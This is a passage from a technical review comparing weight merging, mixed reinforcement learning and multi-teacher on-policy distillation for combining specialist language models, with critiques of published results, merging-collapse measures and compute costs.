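| Iso-C | −0.47 (33%) | −1.97 (12%) | −5.36 (0%) |

Hitit and colleagues conclude that only task arithmetic reliably improves on the base model, usually by less than one point. Boosted TIES beat the base model almost as often, but by less. The published Boosted TIES figures for Qwen3 8B are nearly identical to those for task arithmetic at every merge size, which may be a mistake.

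They also report that task arithmetic beat the best single checkpoint for three of the four base models, but this comparison looks unreliable. The same table lists nine of the twelve Qwen3 4B checkpoints and eight of the twelve Qwen3 8B checkpoints as better than the "best" one for that model, so those reference checkpoints can't have been the best. For Llama 3.1 8B, the merge of all twelve scored 0.58 points below the reference checkpoint.

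### Averaging did well by staying close to the base

Differences in the merging coefficients may explain much of this ranking. Hitit and colleagues set every coefficient to 1, which under their written formula would add all the task vectors at full strength. But they left on a setting in mergekit, the merging software, that divides the sum by the number of models. Their "task arithmetic" was therefore plain averaging, and each component in a merge of twelve contributed only a twelfth of its changes.

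The task vectors were nearly orthogonal, so the setting greatly affects how far the merged model moves. If twelve task vectors have equal length and are at right angles, their average is 29% as long as one of them, and their sum is about three and a half times as long.

With the setting on, changing λ from 0.1 to 1.9 hardly affected accuracy, but λ = 10 reduced it significantly. At λ = 10, each of the twelve changes has a coefficient of 10/12, or 0.83, close to ordinary task arithmetic with λ = 1. With the setting off, accuracy fell quickly as λ rose, even within the usual range. The results therefore support averaging many miscellaneous models, but not adding their changes at full strength.

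TSVM and Iso-C, both with λ = 1, usually moved the weights a distance of 100 to more than 300 from the base, while the other methods generally stayed below 50. For TIES, Hitit and colleagues kept the largest 10% of the entries and set λ to 0.1. The published tests of different λ values cover task arithmetic and TIES but not TSVM or Iso-C, so a smaller λ might have prevented some of the losses with TSVM and Iso-C. The researchers also chose the settings by average accuracy on the evaluation tests, which could favour the methods they tuned.

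Hitit and colleagues suggest that TSVM and Iso-C pushed the models out of the base model's low-loss region. They think TIES is sensitive to λ because it removes small and conflicting changes that would otherwise cancel out. The surviving changes accumulate, even if they don't represent a skill the components share. Jinluan Yang and colleagues suspected a similar build-up of noise when they merged more preference-trained models.

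### What the sixteen tests leave out

The tests measure accuracy in areas such as common sense, science, medicine and reasoning. TruthfulQA is the only one closely related to an alignment objective, and it counts for a sixteenth of the average. The merge of all twelve Llama 3.2 3B checkpoints included both a safety-trained model and one that had lost its refusals, but none of the tests measures whether a model refuses dangerous requests, so the results don't show which tendency prevailed.

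Hitit and colleagues also ran the tests without chat templates, which mark where each message in a conversation begins and ends. This suits multiple-choice scoring, but it isn't how people use chat models, and multiple-choice scores don't measure how well a merged model writes.

In a further experiment, they selected three medical and three mathematics checkpoints for each of the two Qwen models. Merging all six gave nearly the same scores as merging only the three from the relevant field, although boosted task arithmetic and Iso-C showed larger differences on the 4B model. They conclude that merging works better when the components have distinct roles. The experiment suggests that adding a separate field does little harm, but because it compares merges with other merges, it doesn't show how much of each specialist's skill survived the first merge of three.

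### When eight specialists collapse

*An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (Cao, Ran and colleagues, 2026) reported much larger losses from merging narrowly specialized models. Cao, Ran and colleagues call severe losses that appear after a merge "merging collapse", but set no fixed threshold.

Their first experiment used GLUE, a collection of short language-understanding tests. They fine-tuned eight base models from the Llama, Qwen and T5 families separately on each of eight GLUE tasks, then merged the eight fine-tuned versions of each base model. Average performance losses were between 13% and 34% for linear averaging, task arithmetic, TIES and SLERP, and between 21% and 66% for DARE.

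The second experiment used 64 public LoRA models built on Mistral-7B. The researchers formed 25 random groups of eight and merged each group with linear averaging, task arithmetic and TIES. They scored each output by how closely its wording matched a reference answer. In two-thirds of the groups, the worst-affected task lost more than 30% of its score, and only one group stayed within 10% of its components' scores.

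The table shows the GLUE results for Qwen2.5-7B, as percentages of correct answers.

| Test | Component | Linear averaging | TIES | DARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 86.1 | 82.5 | 62.2 | 0.0 |
| MNLI (does one sentence imply or contradict another?) | 90.8 | 86.1 | 88.2 | 27.0 |
| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 88.0 | 74.0 | 55.4 | 31.6 |
| QNLI (does a sentence answer a question?) | 95.3 | 88.3 | 64.4 | 50.5 |
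| QQP (do two questions ask the same thing?) | 88.0 | 63.2 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| RTE (does one text imply another?) | 89.9 | 88.1 | 89.5 | 47.7 |
| SST-2 (is a film review positive?) | 96.0 | 94.5 | 94.4 | 0.0 |
| WNLI (does a pronoun refer to a given noun?) | 78.9 | 19.7 | 16.9 | 43.7 |

### What the extreme scores mean

The clearest case of collapse seems to be WNLI, where the component scored 78.9% and the averaged model 19.7%. The published scores are all multiples of 1/71, which matches the 71 questions in WNLI's validation set, so the component answered 56 correctly and the averaged model 14. A difference of 42 questions is far too large to be noise, even on such a small test.

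But WNLI has only two possible answers, so a model that had forgotten the task and guessed would get about half right. To get only 14, the merged model must have favoured wrong answers or written something the scoring program didn't accept. WNLI's validation set also reuses some sentences from the training set with the opposite label, so a model that partly remembers its training examples can do worse than chance.

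WNLI, a small test, also has a large effect on the average. Linear averaging lost an average of 17.4% across all eight tasks, but 9.2% across the other seven. With Qwen2.5-14B, leaving out WNLI reduces the average loss from 19.0% to 9.6%.

On QQP, retention understates the damage. All five merging methods gave Qwen2.5-7B the same score, 63.2%, and about 63% of the question pairs in this test are not duplicates, so the merged models were probably answering "not a duplicate" almost every time. Their retention was 72%, although giving that answer for every pair would have scored about the same.

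The two scores of zero under DARE probably involve an output failure. CoLA and SST-2 each have many hundreds of questions with two possible answers, so random guesses would get many right. A model that writes unusable text or labels the scorer can't read would get zero. Cao and colleagues link DARE's results to failures on certain tasks in earlier work, but show no sample outputs to confirm the cause. They also don't give the drop rate, which matters because DARE can break a model when fine-tuning has changed its weights too much. The model would be unusable either way, but fixing its output format is a different problem from restoring a lost skill.

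Cao and colleagues argue that the choice of tasks matters but the choice of merging method hardly does. On GLUE, their statistical tests gave a p-value of about 2 × 10⁻³⁶ for differences between tasks and 0.575 for differences between methods. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

There is strong evidence that the choice of tasks matters, but weaker evidence that the choice of merging method doesn't, because three of the five methods were nearly the same in practice. Linear averaging, task arithmetic and SLERP scored within three points of one another on every test with Qwen2.5-7B. Methods that differed more could produce very different losses. With Llama 3.1 8B, the average loss was 66% with DARE and 22% with linear averaging.

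### Comparing what happens inside the models

If some combinations fail under almost any method, a developer would like to identify them before merging. Cao and colleagues propose comparing the models' hidden states, the lists of numbers that a layer produces as it processes an input:

1. Take five examples from each task and run every component on all of them.
2. For each pair of components, measure the average distance between their last-layer hidden states.
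3. Rescale the distances, so that the closest pair in the group has a similarity of 1 and the furthest pair has a similarity of 0:

   similarity = (largest distance − this pair's distance) / (largest distance − smallest distance)

4. Calculate a difficulty score for each component:

   merging difficulty = 1 / (its average similarity to the other components)

For the Qwen2.5-3B specialists, the WNLI component had an average similarity of 0.205, so its difficulty score was 1/0.205, or about 4.9. The QQP component scored 2.5, and the other six scored between 1.5 and 1.8. WNLI and QQP lost the most performance under linear averaging.

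Cao and colleagues merged all 28 possible pairs of these specialists to compare hidden-state similarity with conflicts between the weights. For the weights, they measured the size of the differences between two task vectors, how often their signs disagreed, the size of those disagreements, and their cosine similarity. The p-values for these measures ranged from 0.085 to 0.979. For hidden-state similarity, they were between 0.001 and 0.006 with four merging methods, and 0.145 with DARE.

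A p-value doesn't show how strong a relationship is. If each calculation used all 28 pairs, the four significant results correspond to correlations of roughly 0.5 to 0.6, so hidden-state similarity would account for between a quarter and a third of the variation in losses. The best weight measure would have a correlation of about 0.33, which a test with 28 pairs could easily miss. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't shown that weight conflicts are irrelevant. The pairs also aren't independent, because each specialist appears in seven of them.

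The difficulty score is more useful for identifying one exceptional component than for ranking the rest. In one group of eight LoRA models, the component with by far the highest score, 8.15, lost at least 68% with every method. But two components with scores of 1.62 and 1.94 lost at least 30% with every method, while one with a score of 2.78 never lost more than 17%. Among the seven components other than the highest-scoring one, the published figures show no useful correlation between difficulty and loss.

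Cao and colleagues also tried using the score to choose better combinations. In another LoRA group, they replaced the component that had collapsed with more compatible ones. The worst loss fell from 70.8% to 17.8% in one new group and 19.1% in another. This is encouraging, but they already knew which component had failed, and removing it would probably have helped however they chose its replacement. A stronger test would be to use the score to choose between groups before merging any of them.

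### What the bound proves

Cao and colleagues support the hidden-state measure with a mathematical bound. Let Δ be the largest distance between any two components' hidden states, averaged over inputs as a root mean square. Let d be the number of values in each hidden state. The distortion of a merged model is its mean squared distance from whichever component it matches worst. Their introduction states that no weighted average can achieve a distortion below

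Δ² × d / (2(d + 1))

Two components are enough to show that this can't be a minimum for every case. Suppose their hidden states are a distance Δ apart and the merged model's hidden state is halfway between them. It is Δ/2 from each, so its distortion is Δ²/4. The formula also gives Δ²/4 when d is 1, but Δ²/3 when d is 2, and it approaches Δ²/2 when d is large. For any d above 1, the midpoint has lower distortion than the supposed minimum.

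The introduction reverses the result. The theorem and its proof give the formula as an upper bound on the distortion of the best weighted average. They also show that every merge has a distortion of at least Δ²/4. The lowest achievable distortion lies between these two values and depends on how the components are arranged.

The upper limit is reached when there are d + 1 components, all equally far apart. With fewer components, the worst case is less severe. For N components at equal distances, the lowest possible distortion is Δ² × (N − 1)/(2N):

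| Components, all equally far apart | Lowest possible distortion |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25 × Δ² |
| 3 | 0.33 × Δ² |
| 8 | 0.44 × Δ² |
| Very many | close to 0.5 × Δ² |

The three-component case also shows that Δ²/4 isn't always achievable, although the theorem describes it as the attainable minimum.

This affects the test that Cao and colleagues offer developers, which counts a set of models as mergeable only if the upper limit is within an acceptable distortion. Suppose Δ is 1, the acceptable distortion is 0.3 and d is in the thousands. The test rejects the merge because the upper limit, 0.5, exceeds 0.3, but two components with these values could be merged with a distortion of 0.25. If the theorem's assumptions held, passing the test would guarantee a good enough merge, but models that fail it may still merge well enough.

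The proof also relies on demanding assumptions. It treats the hidden states of an averaged model as the average of its components' hidden states. It derives this from linear mode connectivity, but low loss along the line between two models doesn't mean that hidden states change linearly along that line. The theorem also assumes that every weighted average of the components has low training loss. If that were true for each component's task, averaging shouldn't cause a collapse. The measured correlation may still be useful, but the theorem doesn't explain it.

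### Why simple weight statistics miss some conflicts

Cai and colleagues also found that simple weight statistics poorly predicted the loss of tool use in FusionEval. They compared several merges of the Qwen3-4B specialists by the total size of the weight change, its cosine similarity to the tool-use component's change, and how often its signs conflicted with that component's most important changes.

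Among Fisher merging settings, smaller changes and higher cosine similarity went with better tool use. These patterns did not hold between methods. TIES made the largest change but did about as well as one Fisher merge. Another Fisher merge beat a DARE merge at tool use despite a lower cosine similarity, and TIES had fewer sign conflicts than two DARE merges but did no better. Cai and colleagues advise against choosing settings by any single statistic of this kind.

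One reason is that moving the weights the same distance can raise the loss by very different amounts, depending on how sharply the loss curves. *USA* (2026), a paper on distillation for language agents, gives an approximate upper limit on a component's extra loss. Much like Song and Zheng's limit for averaging, it depends on the greatest curvature and the square of the distance moved. This limit assumes the merge moves in the worst direction, so it can greatly overstate the extra loss.

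Ding, Xiong and Yang (2026), in *Local Conflict, Targeted Repair*, use the curvature in the direction of the actual movement:

extra loss = effect of the slope + ½ × (distance moved)² × (average curvature in that direction)

Suppose two changes each have a length of 1 and the slope has no effect. The change in a direction with a curvature of 0.1 adds 0.05 to the loss, while the one in a direction with a curvature of 10 adds 5, a hundred times as much. A statistic based only on length would be the same for both.

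Ding and colleagues studied sequential training, not merging. They trained Qwen3-4B with reinforcement learning on code, mathematics, question answering and creative writing, in that order. Its mathematics score fell from 66.5 after the mathematics stage to 59.9 after question answering and 57.7 after creative writing. In a separate run on all four domains together, the overall training directions for mathematics and question answering were almost orthogonal, so they didn't appear to conflict.

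The conflict was easier to see in individual neurons. The neurons that training changed most overlapped by less than 19% between any two domains. But the neurons most active during mathematics and question answering overlapped by about 52%. Changing a neuron for one domain can therefore disturb another domain that uses it, even if training on the second domain barely changed that neuron.

Hitit and colleagues found a similar pattern in their public checkpoints. The overall cosine similarity between two task vectors was usually close to zero, but the vectors pointed in similar directions in some layers and in opposite directions in others.

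Ding and colleagues then reversed some of the changes from the question-answering stage, choosing them by size, whether they affected shared neurons and whether they conflicted with the mathematics changes. Reversing 9.8% recovered 57.4% of the mathematics loss with little effect on question answering. The curvature for mathematics was four to seven times as high in the selected direction as in comparable random directions. This is good evidence that a small part of an update caused much of the damage. However, it comes from one base model and one training order. It also explains the damage after the fact, and the study did not use the measure to decide which models to merge.

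### Comparing behaviour before and after merging

Other approaches examine what the models do with actual inputs. Wang, Duan and colleagues (2026), in *M-Loss*, measure how much averaging the weights differs from averaging the models' outputs, using unlabelled data. The difference arises because each layer applies a non-linear function to its results. For one unit in a network, with values a and b in two components, it is

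M-Loss = |f((a + b)/2) − (f(a) + f(b))/2|

where f is the non-linear function. A common choice, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. If a is 5 and b is 3, both calculations give 4 and the M-Loss is zero. If a is 2 and b is −2, averaging first gives 0, but applying ReLU first gives values of 2 and 0, which average to 1. The M-Loss is therefore 1.

Wang and colleagues show that the expected M-Loss grows with the square of the typical difference between the fine-tuned models' values and the base model's, which gives another reason why models close to a shared base merge well. They also use M-Loss to adjust how much TIES trims from each unit, keeping more of the changes where M-Loss is low.

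A low M-Loss means that the merged model behaves like an ensemble of its components, which may not be what a developer wants. Suppose a harmlessness component is very likely to refuse a dangerous request and a helpfulness component is very likely to answer it. A merged model could reproduce the average of their outputs perfectly and still be less safe than the harmlessness component alone.

*To Mix or To Merge* (2026) uses Kullback–Leibler divergence to measure how much the models' output probabilities differ. For mathematics, coding and science, merging a specialist with others that gave similar probabilities in its domain could improve its performance further, while merging it with specialists whose probabilities differed more brought no extra gain. The finding suggests which components might help one another, but a lack of extra gain isn't the same as a collapse in performance.

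*Learning Not To Interfere* tests for interference more directly by adding other components' task vectors to one fixed specialist and checking whether its performance falls. It uses the result to change the components before merging, training each one to keep its predictions on its own task and match the base model's predictions on the other tasks. This requires examples from the other tasks, but not labels.

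### Would these measures work for alignment objectives?

None of the predictors had a test on components trained for different alignment objectives.

| Source | What it compares | Where the researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Cao and colleagues | Hidden states and weight conflicts | GLUE and general language tasks |
| Cai and colleagues | Size, direction and signs of weight changes | Tool use, in merges of five skills |
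| Ding and colleagues | Curvature and shared neurons | Mathematics, code, question answering and creative writing |
| Wang and colleagues | Averaged weights and averaged outputs | Image classification |
| *To Mix or To Merge* | Output probabilities | Domains including mathematics, code, science and instruction following |

*Learning Not To Interfere* comes closest to answering this question, because one of its MergeBench components was trained for safety. But it tests a way to reduce interference, not a score that predicts which merges will fail.

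Motyka and colleagues merged Polish preference-trained models, and the pair with the most similar weights still lost proactivity. This is a little evidence against relying on weight similarity to predict failure.

Hidden-state distance might work better, but the result would depend on the prompts. A helpfulness model and a harmlessness model may respond almost identically to a request for a recipe and very differently to a request for instructions to build a weapon. If the sample contains mostly ordinary questions, the two models will look compatible even if they conflict on the requests that matter most for safety. A useful test would need to measure the distance separately for dangerous requests, harmless requests that sound dangerous, and questions that often lead models to make up answers. Cao and colleagues' method instead averages the distance over all the examples.

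## When do mixed training or distillation preserve more than merging?

In four controlled comparisons, distilling the specialists into one student preserved the worst-hit skill better than merging their weights, and training on mixed data usually did too. The advantage was modest when the specialists were trained with reinforcement learning from a model that already had some of every skill, and much larger when they were trained with supervised fine-tuning from a raw pretrained model. None of the comparisons tested honesty or harmlessness.

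### Three routes to one model

Three of the comparisons use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks each answer, for example by running code against tests. The model writes several answers to a question, and training makes those that score above the group's average more probable. A developer who wants one model with several such skills has three main options:

1. *Mixed reinforcement learning.* Put the questions from every domain into one training run, and score each answer with the checker for its domain.
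2. *Merging.* Train a separate expert for each domain, then combine their weights.
3. *Multi-teacher on-policy distillation.* Train the same experts, then train one student on its own outputs, with guidance from the expert for each domain at every token (a word or word fragment).

A developer can also train one model on the domains in sequence, but later stages may damage earlier skills. In *MOPD*, Ma, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on instruction following, then mathematics, then software engineering. The final model kept 98% of the instruction-following specialist's gain but only 57% of the mathematics specialist's. Its mathematics scores fell during the software stage.

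### The distillation loop

Ma and colleagues start with a model that has had general supervised fine-tuning. They make one copy per domain and train it by reinforcement learning, then freeze these experts, which become the teachers. Another copy of the starting model becomes the student. Each training step then works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of questions from all the domains.
2. Have the student write an answer to each question, and record the probability it gave to each token.
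3. Send each answer to the teacher for that question's domain. The teacher doesn't write anything. It calculates the probabilities it would have given at every position in the student's answer.
4. Update the student to bring its probabilities closer to the teacher's.

The quantity to minimise is the reverse Kullback–Leibler divergence, averaged over the positions in the answer:

divergence at one position = sum over possible tokens of student probability × log(student probability / teacher probability)

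It is zero when the two models agree exactly. In the simpler of two versions that Ma and colleagues tested, each token the student wrote gets a score:

score = log(teacher probability) − log(student probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.2 and the teacher gives it 0.6, the score is log(0.6/0.2), or about +1.1, and training makes the token more probable. If the student gave it 0.5 and the teacher gives it 0.05, the score is about −2.3 and training makes the token less probable. Because every token gets its own score, the student gets far more information from each answer than it would from ordinary reinforcement learning, which gives the whole answer a single score.

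The student could instead learn by imitating the teachers' answers. But those answers don't contain the student's own mistakes, so it would get no training in recovering from them. Researchers call this mismatch between training and use "exposure bias".

Distillation works best between related models, even though it doesn't combine their weights. Ma and colleagues replaced their mathematics teacher with Qwen3-235B-A22B, a much larger model that is better at mathematics. The student's score on the AIME 2026 competition problems fell from 54.5% to 51.6%. With the original teacher, it reached 65.3%. The larger model gave low probabilities to much of what the student wrote, so the student mostly learned what not to write. In the second version, which compares the teacher's 64 most probable tokens at each position, training collapsed and the student scored below 1%.

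### Worst-case retention in four comparisons

Ma and colleagues compared the approaches on Qwen3-30B-A3B, with experts in mathematics, instruction following and software engineering. Several of them work at Xiaomi, which uses the method in its own models. *To Mix or To Merge* started with Qwen3-4B-Base, applied supervised fine-tuning on 14 million examples, and used experts in mathematics, code, science, instruction following and tool use. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (Siye Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2026; separate from the earlier Wu study on interpolation) covered the same five domains with two instruction-tuned Qwen3 models. FusionEval also covers these five domains, but Cai and colleagues trained its experts by supervised fine-tuning from pretrained models.

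The table gives worst-case retention in percent, calculated from published scores for the first three studies. For each study, it shows the main merge or the one with the highest average.

| Study and model | Merge | Mixed training | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | 92.0 (TIES) | 96.1 | 97.4 |
| Wu and colleagues, 4B | 83.7 (task arithmetic) | 81.2 | 96.5 |
| Wu and colleagues, 8B | 86.4 (task arithmetic) | 88.6 | 94.6 |
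| Ma and colleagues, 30B | 90.1 (task arithmetic) | 95.3 | 93.9 |
| FusionEval, 4B | 47.2 (task arithmetic) | 59.6 | 70.8 |
| FusionEval, 8B | 56.1 (DELLA) | 59.0 | 85.9 |

Ma and colleagues report a clearer advantage for distillation because they average the share of each expert's gain that each method keeps. Distillation kept 94%, mixed reinforcement learning 88% and task arithmetic 86%. Distillation's lead over task arithmetic is less secure than it looks, because it comes from solving about one more of the 60 mathematics problems, averaged over repeated attempts, and eight more of the 500 software tasks, each attempted once. Task arithmetic was slightly better at instruction following.

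The choice of merging method matters more than these differences. Plain averaging kept only 33% of the gains in the same experiment. In *To Mix or To Merge*, plain averaging had a mean score of 53.7 over nine tests, compared with 61.0 for TIES, 61.2 for mixed reinforcement learning and 61.6 for distillation. The last three all beat the experts, which averaged 60.2 on their own tests. Comparing distillation only with plain averaging would therefore greatly overstate its advantage over merging.

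Wu and colleagues found the same weakness in averaging, but a larger merging coefficient, λ, made the model write out its reasoning when it shouldn't. They used Qwen3-8B in a mode that should answer without doing this first. As λ rose from 0.3 to 1, the share of the merged model's answers with a reasoning trace rose from almost none to about 66%, and the average answer grew from 2,042 to 7,334 tokens. They chose 0.6 by comparing values on the evaluation tests, and choosing it this way could favour merging slightly.

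### Why reasoning gains and instruction following suffers

The next table shows some of Wu and colleagues' scores for Qwen3-8B. The expert column gives the score of the expert trained for each test's domain.

| Test | Starting model | Expert | Merge | Mixed | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME25 (mathematics) | 19.0 | 39.2 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 37.1 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 46.0 | 52.5 | 54.4 | 54.5 | 52.2 |
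| LiveCodeBench v6 (code) | 45.9 | 50.9 | 51.4 | 51.1 | 51.1 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 83.3 | 88.9 | 87.6 | 83.9 | 88.7 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 25.9 | 42.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 | 42.8 |
| BFCLv3 (tool use) | 58.6 | 64.9 | 63.5 | 65.6 | 62.2 |

Merging and mixed training both beat the mathematics expert but fell short of the instruction-following expert. Mixed training kept only 11% of that expert's gain on IFEval, while merging kept 77% and distillation kept 96%. Distillation was the weakest of the three at tool use, where it kept 57% of the gain, though on the 4B model it matched the tool-use expert.

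Wu and colleagues attribute the pattern to how much training in one domain helps the others. Training the 8B model on mathematics alone raised its GPQA-Diamond score to 52.4, almost exactly the score from training on science. Training on the other domains did not similarly improve instruction following, and the 4B instruction-following expert scored 9.8 points below the starting model on tool use.

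They found the same grouping in the weights. In a middle layer of the 8B model, the task vectors for mathematics and science had a cosine similarity of 0.051, while no pair involving instruction following or tool use exceeded 0.0023 in absolute value. Even at 0.051, the vectors are nearly perpendicular, so the mathematics and science changes are close only relative to those other pairs.

This affects each route differently:

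- *Merging* with λ = 0.6 applies about 60% of each expert's change. The other reasoning experts make up the difference in mathematics, science and code, but nothing does so for instruction following. The merges kept 57% and 66% of the IFBench gain on the two models.
- *Mixed training* improves instruction following roughly in proportion to the number of such questions it sees, and they made up only 19% of the data. A larger share might have closed the gap.
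- *Distillation* gives every domain its own teacher, so it depends less on help from the others. The student also has no reward for getting answers right, only for matching its teachers, and it didn't beat them on average.

A distilled student can also outperform its teachers. The student in *To Mix or To Merge* beat its teachers on average, and when Ma and colleagues applied their method to Xiaomi's 309-billion-parameter MiMo-V2-Flash, the student scored higher than the relevant teacher on five of seven tests. Learning from several teachers may let skills carry over between domains.

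*To Mix or To Merge* also found that the reasoning domains helped one another, but when pairs of experts were merged with TIES, the benefit could go to only one of the two domains. Adding the code expert to the mathematics expert raised the AIME 2024 score from 77.7 to 80.3, but the same kind of pairing lowered the LiveCodeBench v5 score from the code expert's 65.0 to 60.4. Tool use gained 3.1 points from merging with the code expert, though training on code alone had barely improved it. The paper suggests that other skills become useful for tool use once the model has learned to make tool calls.

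Small average changes can also hide larger changes on individual problems. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, the paper's figures show that mixed training did better than the mathematics expert on 12 and worse on 9. On one problem the success rate rose from 5% to 55%, and on another it fell from 81% to 58%. (The paper's text gives 16 gains and 11 losses, which doesn't match its own table.)

### What ordinary scores can miss

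Mixed training had one apparent drawback that didn't show in the benchmark averages. *To Mix or To Merge* asked each model to judge whether its own reasoning was good enough to support a correct answer. Over four tests, these judgements averaged 83.3 out of 100 for the starting model, 82.3 for the merged model and 81.0 for the distilled model, but only 58.1 for the mixed model, which scored 27.5 on IFEval.

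The paper attributes this to interference between domains during mixed training, but the test has weaknesses. Each model judged its own answers, so the answers differed between models, and the researchers used only one wording for the request. They also counted any reply without a readable verdict as a judgement that the reasoning was insufficient, so a formatting problem could account for part of the drop.

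Wu and colleagues tested whether combining the experts taught the 4B model to solve new problems or made it more reliable on problems it could already solve. All three routes beat the starting model with one attempt at each AIME problem, but none beat it by a measurable margin with 32 attempts. The mathematical gains the routes preserved were therefore mostly in getting a problem right at the first attempt.

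None of the routes produced a model that scored below the starting model on two skills left out of training, recalling facts and reasoning over long documents. But in MergeBench, multi-task models kept less of the base model's other abilities than merged models did. This may be because MergeBench's multi-task models learned mainly by supervised fine-tuning, but the two studies also used different models and tests.

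### FusionEval's student had a head start

FusionEval gives the strongest evidence for distillation, but Cai and colleagues had trained the student on a random 70% of every domain's data before distillation. The table reports the two steps separately. The first two figures in each cell are mean and worst-case retention in percent, and the third is the BFCLv3 tool-use score.

| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
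|---|---|---|
| Merge with the highest mean | 90.8 / 47.2 / 31.1 | 99.0 / 56.1 / 37.8 |
| Student trained on mixed data | 74.1 / 59.6 / 63.7 | 77.3 / 59.0 / 63.1 |
| Student after imitating experts' answers | 78.4 / 64.9 / 63.7 | 82.6 / 61.5 / 65.0 |
| Student after on-policy distillation | 89.9 / 70.8 / 66.1 | 95.5 / 85.9 / 66.9 |

The tool-use experts scored 66.0 and 67.5. Mixed training had already brought the students to within five points of them, so distillation only had to preserve that skill and improve it slightly. These results suggest that mixed training preserved tool use where merging lost it, and that distillation then corrected much of what mixed training had done badly. On Qwen3-4B, distillation raised IFEval from 64.8 to 77.5, compared with 69.4 for the task-arithmetic merge and 86.0 for the expert.

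Distillation's weakest result was in science. The 4B student scored 36.7 on GPQA-Diamond, up from 30.9 before distillation but far below the expert's 51.9 and task arithmetic's 51.4. Although distillation had the higher worst-case figure, it didn't do better on every test, so the best method depends on which skill the developer most needs to keep.

Cai and colleagues didn't distil into a student without the mixed training or into a merged model, so their experiment doesn't show how much distillation could achieve from either starting point. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) starts distillation from a merged model and reports that this makes the student's outputs overlap more with the teachers', which should help for the same reason that related teachers do. It also uses a frozen copy of the merged model as an extra teacher, to stop the student from losing what it began with.

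Merging probably did so much worse in FusionEval than in the other three studies because only one of FusionEval's five experts had learned to call tools, so the merge had to preserve all of that expert's weight changes. In *To Mix or To Merge*, every expert came from a model that had already been trained on tool use during supervised fine-tuning, and the TIES merge scored 61.7 on BFCLv3, above the tool-use expert's 59.1. The studies also differ in training data and learning rate, so this comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

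### What each route costs

The next table gives total computing time in GPU-hours, including the training of the experts.

| Route | *To Mix or To Merge*, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 4B | Wu and colleagues, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, then merging | 15,779 | 5,220 | 4,670 |
| Mixed reinforcement learning | 10,051 | 3,042 | 3,138 |
| Experts, then distillation | 17,230 | 5,960 | 5,569 |

Mixed training is the cheapest option for a developer who starts with no expert models. *To Mix or To Merge* puts its cost at 58.3% of the cost of distillation and 64% of the cost of merging. When the researchers cut each expert's training to 200 steps, so that the five experts together had as many steps as the mixed run, the merged model averaged 57.0 and the mixed model 61.2.

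The order reverses if the experts already exist, because merging them then takes almost no compute, while distillation took between 741 and 1,452 GPU-hours in these two studies. In FusionEval, task arithmetic took 0.62 minutes on the 4B model. Distillation on 16 GPUs took 10.2 hours for the 4B model and 12.8 hours for the 8B model, or about 163 and 205 GPU-hours. These times exclude training the experts and the student's earlier training on mixed data.

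### What developers report doing

Cohere's *Command A* report describes merging as central to the model's training. The company used supervised fine-tuning to train six experts, one each for code, safety, mathematics, multilingual use, answering from retrieved documents, and long texts. It merged them, trained six new experts from the result by reinforcement learning, and merged again. Cohere values merging because it can change the balance between skills without retraining, and because teams can work in parallel. It then trained the merged model further on human preferences, so the way the released model interacts with users doesn't come from merging alone.

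Many reports from 2026 describe distillation instead. *MOPD-Router* (2026) lists MiMo-V2-Flash, GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4, Kimi K3 and Nemotron-Cascade 2 among the models whose developers have used it. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 had more than ten teachers. Other developers describe their recipes directly:

| Report | Teachers | Distinctive choice |
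|---|---|---|
| *Motif 3* (2026) | Seven specialists | Uses only the teacher's probability for the token the student wrote |
| *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) | Five, mostly for software and agent tasks | Rejects merging because gains in one domain may cause losses in another |
| *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) | Twelve, including safety, human preference and abstention | Compares probabilities for every possible token |
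| *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) | One for reasoning and agent tasks, one for alignment | Chooses the teacher by type of task |

The popularity of these recipes is weak evidence that they retain capabilities better, and KAT-Coder's developers justify their choice with an argument rather than a measurement. *To Mix or To Merge* finds distillation only slightly better than the best weight merge and suggests that leading developers may prefer distillation because they can change each teacher's influence during training.

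Distillation can also favour some domains over others. In tests on a 3-billion-parameter model, *Open-MOPD* (2026) found that when the training loss is summed over tokens, each domain's influence depends on how much text the student writes for it, not on its number of questions. If a mathematics answer takes 10,000 tokens and a refusal takes 100, a batch with equal numbers of each gets about 1% of its training signal from refusals. Ma and colleagues' formula avoids this particular imbalance by dividing by the length of each answer, whereas *Beam Model Technical Report* describes averaging over all the tokens in a batch.

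Solar Open 2, Beam and Command A all had experts for safety or other alignment objectives, but the four controlled comparisons didn't test whether a student keeps what a safety teacher learned. Their closest measures are the instruction-following tests IFEval and IFBench. Jinluan Yang and colleagues' comparison of merging with data mixing is still the direct evidence on helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness together, but it didn't include distillation.
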